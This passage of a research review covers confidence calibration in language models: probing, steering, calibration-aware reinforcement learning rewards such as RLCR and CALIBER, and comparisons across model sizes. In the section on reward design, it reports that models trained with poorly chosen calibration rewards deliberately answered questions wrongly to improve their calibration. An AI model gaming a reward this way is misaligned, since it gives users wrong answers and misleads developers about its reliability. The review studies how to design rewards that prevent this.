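Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular too, and a model may encode the same information in more than one direction. Miao and Ungar therefore compared sets of ten directions for accuracy and for stated confidence, and found them about as far apart as random sets. When they removed all ten accuracy directions, the probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its predictive power. The model thus seems to make little use of the information that best predicts its accuracy when it states its confidence.

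They also showed that a related direction affects the confidence a model states. They computed this direction as the average difference between hidden states when the model stated high confidence and when it stated low confidence. Adding it to the hidden states while Llama 3.1 8B wrote its replies to maths problems raised the model's average stated confidence from 45% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18%.

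To improve calibration, Miao and Ungar combined the two tools. For each question, the probe estimated the model's accuracy, and they then shifted the hidden states by the amount that should make the model state that number. On maths problems, this had the following effect:

| Model | ECE, ordinary stated confidence | ECE, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
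| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

This is strong evidence that the models contain useful information, but the method doesn't train them to use it. The probe was trained on questions with known answers, as P(IK) is, and the adjustment makes the model output the probe's estimate. A developer could just as well show users that estimate directly. Like P(IK), the probe predicts whether the model will answer a question correctly, so it can't distinguish a good answer from a bad one to the same question.

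Miao and Ungar argue that post-trained models are overconfident because their stated confidence fails to reflect information they still have about their accuracy. The evidence is indirect, since the probe results they describe in detail come from a base model. For post-trained models, they showed that the base model's direction for controlling stated confidence still worked. Using it, they could lower the average stated confidence of Llama's chat version from 88% to 11%. This shows that post-training preserved the control over the stated number, but not that it preserved the accuracy signal.

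They also found that when a model was asked to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one reply, the directions for accuracy and stated confidence became opposed, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. They attribute this to interference from reasoning, but they took the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The instruction to solve the problem must therefore have been enough to cause the change.

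### How much does asking recover?

If stated confidence fails because models never learned to produce it, training on that skill should help more than changing the prompt. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, trained three post-trained models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to do this. The model answers a question and then assigns a probability qᵢ to each percentage i from 0 to 100. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

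Σᵢ qᵢ × (y − i/100)².

Like the squared-error penalty described earlier, this loss is lowest when the stated confidence matches the chance of being right. For answers that are right two thirds of the time, the model does best by stating 67%. Training requires labels for which answers are right, but nobody has to supply a correct confidence for each one.

The models trained on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. Li and colleagues then tested them on new questions from that set and on four other datasets. Average ECEs over all five were:

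| Model | Before training | Prompting for several guesses, three times | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 | 0.276 | 0.108 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.378 | 0.360 | 0.287 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.439 | 0.417 | 0.188 |

For these smaller models, the more elaborate prompt barely helped, while training cut average error by between a quarter and three fifths. AUROC also improved, so training did more than lower the models' stated confidence. The improvement extended to subjects the training didn't cover. On TriviaQA, the Llama model's ECE fell from 0.190 to 0.039, though the Qwen model's fell only from 0.430 to 0.355.

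The "partial recovery" from asking alone therefore comes mostly from correcting the overall level of confidence, and it depends on the model and the prompt. ECE fell most for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B-Chat on short factual questions, where asking for four guesses usually gave less than half the ECE of sampled answers. Discrimination improved less and less consistently, and sampling several replies was much better than asking at finding errors in maths. None of these studies compares a chat model's stated confidence with its base model's semantic confidence on the same questions using both ECE and AUROC, so the share of the loss that asking recovers is not yet known.

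## Reinforcement learning for reasoning and confidence before and after thinking

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and developers train them largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The working gives a model two chances to assess itself. Before thinking, it can only estimate how often it would get the question right. After thinking, it can judge the particular solution it has written. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, define the two estimates as

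before: P(right | question)

after: P(right | question, reasoning, answer).

Suppose a model solves a problem in six of ten attempts. Before thinking, its confidence should be 0.6 every time. After thinking, it might give 0.9 to six of its solutions and 0.15 to the other four. These values still average 0.6, as they must if both estimates are calibrated, but they also help identify the wrong solutions. Training could improve one estimate and damage the other. The estimate before thinking may be harder, because a model usually can't foresee where its reasoning will lead. For this reason, Nakkiran and colleagues predicted that chain-of-thought would break semantic calibration.

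### One model trained in three ways

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of maths problems. They trained the first by supervised fine-tuning on solutions from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, keeping only solutions with the correct final answer. They trained the second using GRPO with a reward for correct answers. They trained the third by on-policy distillation, in which it wrote its own solutions and learned to match the larger model's probabilities at each token.

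Their confidence score uses the k most likely next tokens at each position:

c = −(1/k) Σ log p(token).

The score is high when one token dominates, because the other candidates then have tiny probabilities. With k = 3, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a score of 3.08, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.11. The score can rank problems or solutions, but it isn't a probability, so it can't be calibrated in the usual sense.

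For confidence before reasoning, Li and colleagues took the score at the first token of the reply. They then checked whether it was higher on problems the model could solve, meaning that the most common answer among its sampled solutions was right. The AUROCs were:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.618 | 0.729 | 0.415 | 0.613 | 0.594 |
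| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.592 | 0.520 | 0.411 | 0.580 | 0.526 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.464 | 0.382 | 0.180 | 0.255 | 0.320 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.661 | 0.694 | 0.486 | 0.734 | 0.644 |

AIME is an American school competition with only 30 problems a year, so chance could easily explain the smaller differences in the AIME columns. MATH500 has 500 problems, and the gap there between reinforcement learning and distillation is far too large to be due to chance.

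An AUROC of 0.320 means that the reinforcement-learning model tended to be more confident on problems it would fail. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.680, better than the distilled model's 0.644, so the first token still carries information about difficulty, although Li and colleagues interpret the result as a weaker ability to assess difficulty. A user would need problems with known answers to learn that the score should be reversed. The first word of a reply is often a stock opening, so the score may mostly measure how fixed that opening has become.

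After reasoning, the reinforcement-learning model did best. Li and colleagues averaged the score over each finished solution and compared three ways of choosing among many solutions to the same problem. The table gives average accuracy over the four test sets.

| Model | Majority vote | Vote among the most confident 10% | Single most confident solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.2% | 46.4% | 42.3% |
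| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.8% | 54.4% | 47.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57.4% | 62.8% | 56.9% |
| On-policy distillation | 58.5% | 53.5% | 53.2% |

Using confidence in voting clearly helped only the reinforcement-learning model, and it made results worse for the other two trained copies. More than four fifths of that model's 5.4-point gain comes from the AIME sets, where it got about five more of the 60 problems right. Its accuracy rose by 3.5 points on MATH500, or about 17 problems, and didn't change on AMC.

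The point at which the confidence scores of right and wrong solutions separate differs between models. In the reinforcement-learning model, the scores are almost the same at first and move apart after the model has chosen an approach. In the distilled model, right solutions start with higher scores but wrong ones overtake them later, which explains why voting by confidence hurt that model. The supervised fine-tuned model has a fairly steady gap, which helps in stopping bad solutions early. On AIME 2024, stopping its low-confidence solutions early enough to use only 30% of the tokens raised its accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9%.

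Li and colleagues used these patterns to choose which part of each solution to score. Scoring only the last 40% raised the reinforcement-learning model's result slightly, from 62.8% to 63.3%. They also applied the idea to early stopping, but their rule depends on what fraction of its solution a model has completed, which is unknown until the solution is finished.

The test before reasoning ranks problems by difficulty, while the test after reasoning ranks solutions to one problem. Reinforcement learning made the score misleading for one purpose and useful for the other, but because the tests differ, the results don't show that a model's confidence improves by some amount as it thinks. The results also come from token probabilities in one small model on maths problems, and confidence stated in words could behave differently.

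### Do reasoning models state their confidence better?

Two studies published within weeks of each other seem to disagree. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same four base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. It used 1,000 questions from each of six sets: two sets of factual questions, and the maths and non-maths parts of two difficult multiple-choice exams. Each model had to reason about the question, then about its confidence, and then choose one of ten phrases to express that confidence, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain".

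They report that the reasoning models did strictly better in 33 of 36 comparisons. This count slightly overstates the result, because it leaves out one case on maths questions where the reasoning model had the higher ECE (0.105 against 0.094). Six of the comparisons are also doubtful, because two different reasoning models have identical rows in the main tables. The overall pattern is still clear, and accuracy doesn't fully explain it. On one factual set, GLM-Z1 got fewer questions right than its chat counterpart (57% against 64%), but its ECE was lower (0.209 against 0.246) and its AUROC higher (0.721 against 0.643).

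To find out why, Yoon and colleagues cut the reasoning off at ten-percent intervals and asked for an answer and a confidence each time. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as they went on, while the chat models' did not. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 edit the reasoning of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and then asked that model for its confidence again. On TriviaQA this gave:

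| Reasoning shown to the model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the part about confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges such as "I think" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No reasoning | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives hurt calibration the most, much as asking for several guesses had improved it in earlier chat models. Removing the hedges made the model overconfident but raised AUROC, because the model then gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and those two levels separated right answers from wrong ones well.

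Chat models could get similar benefits without further training. When the GLM-4 chat model was given three examples of this slower style of reasoning, its ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. So the benefit seems to come from what a model writes before it states its confidence, rather than from a skill that only reinforcement learning can teach.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, which tested four commercially available reasoning models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. On the harder tests, the models often stated more than 85% confidence even when they were wrong. As with earlier chat models, calibration looked good on test sets where accuracy was above 90% and poor on harder ones such as SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions on which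 every model scored below 40%.

They also varied how long o3-mini and Claude could think. More thinking raised accuracy and lowered ECE on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On SimpleQA, it barely raised accuracy and increased ECE. On questions that the models got wrong at every setting, ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude between the lowest and highest settings.

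On a set of wrong answers, ECE equals the average confidence, so even a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident. The rise in ECE with more thinking is more informative, but Mei and colleagues did not report AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. That separation could have improved if confidence in right answers rose faster.

The two studies mostly answer different questions. Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with chat models, whereas Mei and colleagues tested no chat counterparts and measured how well calibrated the reasoning models were in absolute terms. A model can be better calibrated than its counterpart and still be badly overconfident. The reasoning models Yoon and colleagues tested rarely stated confidence below 55%, and their ECE on the harder factual set was 0.195 to 0.288.

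The two studies seem to conflict over whether more thinking helps, but they started from different baselines. Yoon and colleagues started from no reasoning at all, while the lowest setting in the other study already included some. When Yoon and colleagues tried to extend finished reasoning by adding the word "Wait", calibration didn't reliably improve. The first stretch of thinking may therefore bring most of the benefit, and after that a model that is wrong may just find more reasons to believe its answer.

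Mei and colleagues gave each model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked the copy to find flaws before rating the answer. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude more overconfident.

### What a reward for right answers does to the stated number

Neither study isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. R1-Distill-Qwen, for example, learned to reason by supervised training on another model's output. Damani, Puri and colleagues came closer in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). They trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. The training questions came from a version of HotpotQA in which they had removed some of the paragraphs needed to answer.

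On new questions of the same kind, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. The lower ECE does not reflect better self-assessment, because a model that was always completely certain would also have an ECE of 0.37 at this accuracy, and the trained model's AUROC was 0.50, which is chance level. On six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%, and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46, again matching a model that is always completely certain.

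Finlay and colleagues found the same thing in a different 7-billion-parameter model trained on maths. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy from 76.1% to 78.9%, left ECE at 0.211 and lowered AUROC from 0.644 to 0.502. The reward does not depend on the model's stated confidence, so training does not correct it.

The token probabilities of the model that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA still carried some information about whether its answers were correct. The average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.50 for stated confidence on the same questions. Those probabilities were far too high, with an ECE of 0.36, but they ranked the answers fairly well. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that token probabilities are useful after reinforcement learning if one reads them late enough. On maths, however, the token probabilities' AUROC was only 0.52.

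### Rewards that include the stated confidence

The repairs for preference-trained models changed how the reward treated stated confidence. Damani and colleagues did the same for verifiable rewards. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence q. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

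R = y − (q − y)².

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 1.0, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, which averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. If it states 0.6, it earns 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, and the average is

0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the model gets the highest average reward, p², by stating p as its confidence. Since p² increases with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

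Replacing the squared error with log loss would remove that second property. A model can always get perfect calibration by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence, which gives a reward of 0 under either penalty. With log loss, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being correct would get an average reward of 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073, so the model would get a higher reward by deliberately answering wrong. The same would be true of any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being correct.

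In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out which rewards avoid this problem. If the squared error has weight k, an honest answer earns p − kp(1 − p), which increases with p over the whole range only when k is at most 1. At k = 2, an answer with a 40% chance would earn −0.08, again less than a deliberate error. They also found that models trained with unsafe rewards answered selected questions wrongly to improve their calibration. Some safe rewards penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence and others do the reverse, and the trained models tended towards the error that was penalised less.

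Training with RLCR on HotpotQA worked well. The "separate classifier" below is a second copy of the base model that Damani and colleagues trained to judge answers from the model trained with the ordinary reward.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Six other sets, accuracy | Six other sets, ECE | Six other sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
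| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, with separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Unlike many repairs, RLCR improved discrimination as well as calibration, including on new kinds of questions, with almost no loss of accuracy. When the training data was maths instead, ECE on maths was 0.26 with the ordinary reward and 0.10 with RLCR. The separate classifier matched RLCR's ECE on maths and had a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67), but it generalised less well to other subjects.

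RLCR changes both the reward and what the model writes, so Damani and colleagues tested the two separately. When they told the RLCR model to skip its analysis of uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. When they asked the model trained with the ordinary reward to write such an analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore came from the reward.

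Even so, an ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is high. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to the same question and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer. Outside the training domain, the sum often exceeded 100%, so the model still gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

### Separate training targets before and after thinking

Finlay and colleagues have the model state its confidence before and after thinking, and train the two statements toward different targets. The first target is the share of the model's sampled solutions to the question that are correct, as in P(IK). The second is whether the particular answer is correct. If the model solves a question in six of ten attempts, the first target is 0.6 for all ten, while the second is 1 for the six correct attempts and 0 for the other four.

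Training both together from the start failed because the model's first estimates collapsed to a few values. GRPO compares solutions to the same question, so a reward has little influence if it barely differs between them. All solutions to a question share the same target before thinking, and the first estimates also varied little, so the reward for those estimates gave a weak signal. Finlay and colleagues fixed this by training the first estimate alone for 400 of the 500 steps in the 7B model.

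The table compares the 7B model's confidence after thinking when trained with different rewards. The methods use the same data and algorithm, and the RLCR row shows a version that Finlay and colleagues trained themselves.

| Training | Maths ECE | Maths AUROC | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | GPQA ECE | GPQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before calibration training | 0.208 | 0.644 | 0.276 | 0.763 | 0.419 | 0.584 |
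| Reward for right answers | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.317 | 0.674 | 0.609 | 0.503 |
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.161 | 0.814 | 0.149 | 0.601 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.082 | 0.809 | 0.093 | 0.585 |

CALIBER improved on RLCR in both ECE and AUROC on maths. On the other two sets, it cut ECE by over a third but left AUROC about the same or slightly lower, so the improvement there was mainly in how suitable its stated confidence levels were. The maths figures may be slightly too favourable, because Finlay and colleagues used the same maths questions to choose which checkpoint to report.

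Swapping the two targets made the 7B model's calibration worse on unfamiliar datasets but not on maths. On TriviaQA, its ECE was 0.128 with the targets swapped, against 0.082 for CALIBER. CALIBER also had the lower ECE on every other unfamiliar dataset, for both the 7B model and a 30B one. On maths, the swapped 7B model's ECE was marginally lower than CALIBER's, 0.024 against 0.028.

After thinking, the 7B model's confidence on unfamiliar questions changed only slightly, rising by an average of 5.0 points when its answer was right and falling by 3.6 when it was wrong. A method that asked the 30B model for its confidence only before thinking reached an excellent ECE of 0.023 on maths, but its AUROC of 0.508 suggests that the model stated nearly the same confidence for every question.

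### Adapting to a new subject without answers

Calibration learned on one subject can fail badly on another. In *TTCL*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on maths and tested it on AMC maths problems and Natural Questions. They then continued training on each test set without its answers, a method they call test-time calibration learning.

| Qwen3-8B | AMC accuracy | AMC ECE | Natural Questions accuracy | Natural Questions ECE | Natural Questions AUROC |
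|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62.8% | 0.338 | 9.6% | 0.873 | 0.624 |
| After RLCR on maths | 80.6% | 0.080 | 12.6% | 0.730 | 0.658 |
| After further training without answers | 89.4% | 0.065 | 15.0% | 0.290 | 0.863 |

After RLCR, the model's average confidence on Natural Questions must have been at least 73%, although it got only one question in eight right. Its average confidence on AMC was between 73% and 89%. The model seems to have learned a confidence level that suited maths and applied much the same level to facts it didn't know.

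For the further training, Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each question and treated the most common answer as correct. The target for each solution's stated confidence was the share of samples with the same answer. If 20 of the 32 solutions give one answer, the target for each of those 20 is about 63%. This trains a model to state a confidence very close to its semantic confidence.

The method can reinforce its own mistakes. As training makes the most common answer more common, the confidence target rises too, and the model might end up giving the same wrong answer every time with complete certainty. To slow this down, Zhang and colleagues calculated the targets from a running average that moved only 1% of the way towards the latest samples after each pass through the data.

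They also prove that the error this adds to the calibration objective is at most twice the average gap between an answer's share of the samples and its true chance of being right. The guarantee is therefore weak when the model's semantic confidence is inaccurate, and post-training can distort that confidence. If a model repeats a misconception in all 32 samples, the method will train it to state 100% confidence. After training, the model still had an ECE of 0.290 on Natural Questions, and the researchers tested it on the same questions it had trained on.

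### Too few different numbers

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, observed that models state only a handful of different confidence values even after training with calibration rewards, so many right and wrong answers share the same confidence. Better rewards may not fix this. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that a model which almost always states high confidence before reinforcement learning rarely produces other values during training, so the training cannot reward them. The paper first fine-tunes the model on a wider range of confidences, calculated from the model's own sampled answers, and this improved both calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks. *RL-ARC* (2026) instead changes the reward so that it also uses the confidence the model states about its reasoning.

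Fan and colleagues compute confidence from token probabilities instead of having the model write a number. They reserve one token for high confidence and one for low, then divide the probability of the first by the sum of both. This avoids the error added by sampling a number. If 0.6 is the right confidence and the model writes 0.5 half the time and 0.7 the other half, its average squared error is 0.01 higher than if it always wrote 0.6. The computed confidence is also a smooth function of the network's parameters, so training can directly reduce its squared error while reinforcement learning continues to reward right answers.

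On maths and code, this gave better accuracy and calibration than the methods that have the model write a number. The result is close to a trained version of P(True) that the model computes after its reasoning, and users can see it only if the developer reveals it.

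## Post-trained models compared across sizes

Nearly everyone who uses a language model uses a post-trained one, so results on base models don't settle whether users should trust a larger model's confidence more. In the six Llama, Qwen and Gemma pairs tested on MMLU, the larger assistants had lower ECE, but almost entirely because they answered more questions correctly. Comparisons of other post-trained models mostly show the same pattern. A few also suggest that larger models are better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

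### Early comparisons

Differences between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were an early sign that scale might help. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) tested both models on practice questions for the US medical licensing exams, using the probability each model gave its answer as its confidence. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

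GPT-3.5 answered between 49% and 59% of the questions on these exams correctly, depending on the exam and the prompt. The answers to which it gave a probability of 0.96 were about as accurate as its average answer, so a user could learn almost nothing from that probability. GPT-4 got 84% to 87% right overall, so its 0.96 answers were at least somewhat better than average. Nori and colleagues suggest that calibration may improve with scale, but they compared only two models, and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or training data.

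SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that OpenAI released in 2024, is a harder test. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) asked nine models to answer its questions and state their confidence. The models first answered in their own words, then chose between the right answer and three plausible wrong ones. The table covers two pairs of models. It adds accuracy and ECE, which gives a model's average confidence if the model is overconfident at every confidence level. The sums for answers in the models' own words are rough, because the models declined to answer some questions.

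| Model | Own words: accuracy | ECE | Sum | Four options: accuracy | ECE | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8% | 0.810 | 86% | 44.0% | 0.361 | 80% |
| Llama 3 70B | 12.7% | 0.760 | 89% | 55.8% | 0.239 | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5% | 0.750 | 83% | 47.4% | 0.320 | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 0.450 | 80% | 73.4% | 0.037 | 77% |

With four answer options, all four models stated about the same average confidence. GPT-4o looks very well calibrated because its accuracy happened to be close to that level, while Llama 3 8B looks very poorly calibrated.

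The same habit can make a strong model underconfident on easy questions. On TriviaQA with four options, GPT-4o was right 95.6% of the time, and its ECE was 0.083, slightly higher than without the options. GPT-4o must have stated too little confidence in many of its answers, because a model that was certain of every answer would have an ECE of only 0.044 at this accuracy. So Chhikara can't be right to attribute the rise to inflated confidence.

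### Eleven small models

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) directly tests this explanation on eleven instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, all run on a laptop. The models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, giving an option letter and a whole-number confidence in one reply.

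In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the right answer was always the first option, so a model that always chose A would have scored 100%. He shuffled the options before testing.

| Model | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | ARC AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.495 |
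| Qwen2.5 3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.537 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.4% | 0.546 | 0.531 | 24.8% | 0.539 | 0.503 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.5% | 0.240 | 0.533 | 41.6% | 0.425 | 0.468 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% | 0.164 | 0.538 | 50.7% | 0.401 | 0.519 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.516 | 23.7% | 0.675 | 0.489 |
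| Gemma 3 4B | 72.6% | 0.224 | 0.544 | 41.2% | 0.541 | 0.527 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.509 | 67.1% | 0.262 | 0.640 |

The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both datasets. Shen concludes that ECE falls with size because accuracy rises towards a nearly fixed level of confidence, like model A's constant 0.9 in the earlier example. The Qwen results on ARC support this. Accuracy rose from 34% in the smallest model to 92% in the largest, while average confidence rose only from roughly 83% to 94%.

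In the Qwen family, AUROC rose with model size from about chance to 0.655 on ARC and 0.629 on TruthfulQA. The 14B model made only about a hundred errors on ARC, so the standard error of its AUROC there is about 0.025, and sampling noise is unlikely to explain the rise. The three Llama models stayed close to 0.5. Gemma 3 12B reached 0.640 on TruthfulQA but only 0.509 on ARC, where it answered 89% of questions correctly. Larger Qwen models were therefore better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but none of the eleven models was good at it.

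Correcting the level of confidence is easy by comparison. Temperature scaling failed on the weakest models because, as noted earlier, it can't move a confidence across one half. Shen also tried Platt scaling, which adds a second adjustable number b:

corrected confidence = σ(a × ln(c / (1 − c)) + b).

Here c is the stated confidence and σ is the logistic function. A negative b lowers every confidence, below one half if necessary. For Gemma 3 1B on ARC, temperature scaling lowered ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, and Platt scaling lowered it to 0.030. Platt scaling with a positive a keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so AUROC stayed at 0.516 and the calibrated confidence was still nearly useless for finding errors.

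Shen also measured how much work a person could safely hand over to each model. He used 200 questions with known answers to look for a confidence threshold above which the model's error rate would be at most 20%, with 95% statistical certainty. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and dataset had such a threshold, and none had one when the limit was 10%. Two of the three were Qwen 7B and 14B on ARC, where the models already made few errors. The third was Qwen 14B, the largest model tested, on TruthfulQA. This was the only case in which meeting the limit depended much on stated confidence. By answering only the 44% of questions on which it was most confident, the model cut its error rate from 21.5% to 14.2%.

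### Betting on an answer

Researchers can also infer confidence from a choice the model makes. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested 16 post-trained models on 5,000 questions from eight domains, including arithmetic, logic and social reasoning. It gave each model the same questions in five formats. In one, the model only answered. In another, it also bet between 1 and 10 points, which it won if it was right and lost if it was wrong. The other three let it skip a question, choose between an easy and a hard question, or ask for a tool such as a calculator.

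Bets are a poor substitute for probabilities under this rule. If an answer has a chance p of being right, a bet of w points earns w × (2p − 1) on average. Like the PPO-C reward, this doesn't encourage intermediate values, because the best policy is to bet the maximum on any answer more likely right than wrong. Even a model with perfectly accurate estimates of p would therefore look badly overconfident if someone read its bets as probabilities. The skipping format is easier to interpret. A right answer earns 3 points, a wrong one loses 1 and skipping earns 1, so answering scores more on average than skipping only when p is above one half.

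Wang reports that accuracy rose with size across the three Llama 3.1 models while the "MIRROR gap" stayed flat, and calls this a calibration gap that scale doesn't close. The MIRROR gap is the difference between a model's accuracy when it bets and its accuracy when it simply answers, averaged over the domains. "Calibration gap" is a misleading name for this, because the size of the bets doesn't affect it, and a model that gets more questions right when it bets has a large gap whatever its confidence. In a check on three models, asking for the answer in a fixed format without any bet raised average accuracy from 56.6% to 60.6%, and betting raised it to 70.7%.

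The reported trend also conflicts with the same paper's main results, shown in the first three columns below, where accuracy hardly changes with size and the gap is smallest in the largest model.

| Llama 3.1 | Accuracy, plain question | Accuracy, with bet | MIRROR gap | Agreement between formats | Extra error on combined tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 38.8% | 53.2% | 0.186 | −0.031 | 0.583 |
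| 70B | 41.4% | 50.1% | 0.212 | 0.012 | 0.434 |
| 405B | 39.2% | 46.4% | 0.102 | 0.110 | 0.485 |

The last two columns are more relevant to self-assessment. Agreement between formats is the average correlation between the signs of confidence in the five formats, such as bets, skips and hedging words. If a model had a single sense of which questions were hard for it, these signs would rise and fall together. They were unrelated in the 8B model and weakly related in the 405B model. This hints at improvement, but the signs can agree with each other and still be wrong about which answers are correct.

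For the last column, Wang had models state their confidence on 112 tasks that each combine two domains, and measured how much worse their calibration was than on one domain alone. The 8B model did worst, but its 95% interval overlaps with those of the larger models, though only barely with the 70B's. All 16 models were heavily overconfident on these tasks, with average confidence above 73% and accuracy below 54%. *MIRROR* is good evidence that large models remain overconfident, but weak evidence that size makes no difference, because it has only three models of known size in one family and its headline measure isn't calibration.

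### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

A simpler choice avoids the problem with bets. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, gave 20 recent models multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and then asked them to keep or withdraw each answer. The main score is

withdraw delta = P(withdraw | wrong answer) − P(withdraw | right answer).

A model that withdraws 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones has a delta of 30 points. One that keeps everything has a delta of zero, and so does one that withdraws everything. The score converts easily into the measure used elsewhere. If keeping an answer counts as high confidence and withdrawing it as low confidence, then

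AUROC = ½ + ½ × withdraw delta,

and a delta of 30 points is an AUROC of 0.65.

Cacioli looked for a size trend in three model families, using the 90 questions designed to test self-monitoring, and found a different pattern in each. The last column averages over this task and four others, which cover subjects such as attention and social reasoning.

| Family | Models, smallest first | Delta on 90 questions | Average over five tasks |
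|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | nano, mini, full model | 17.1, 22.4, 27.7 | 5.1, 23.0, 27.9 |
| Qwen | 80B Instruct, 235B, Coder 480B | 30.1, 21.8, 11.2 | 29.5, 23.1, 31.2 |
| Gemma | 1B, 12B, 27B | 18.3, 18.3, 16.7 | 21.0 (12B), 10.9 (27B) |

Cacioli takes this as evidence against any universal effect of size. That conclusion is reasonable, but the individual trends are fragile because each rests on three models that answered each question once. If a model gets 20 of the 90 questions wrong, withdrawing one more of those wrong answers adds 5 points to its delta. A difference of about two such answers would account for the whole rise in GPT-5.4, and about four for the whole fall in Qwen.

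The averages over five tasks are steadier because they use 452 questions. GPT-5.4 still improves with size, and by more than before. Qwen no longer declines, because its 480B model has the highest average of the three. However, that model specializes in programming, which makes it an odd choice for the largest model in a comparison of sizes. Gemma gets worse from 12B to 27B instead of staying flat.

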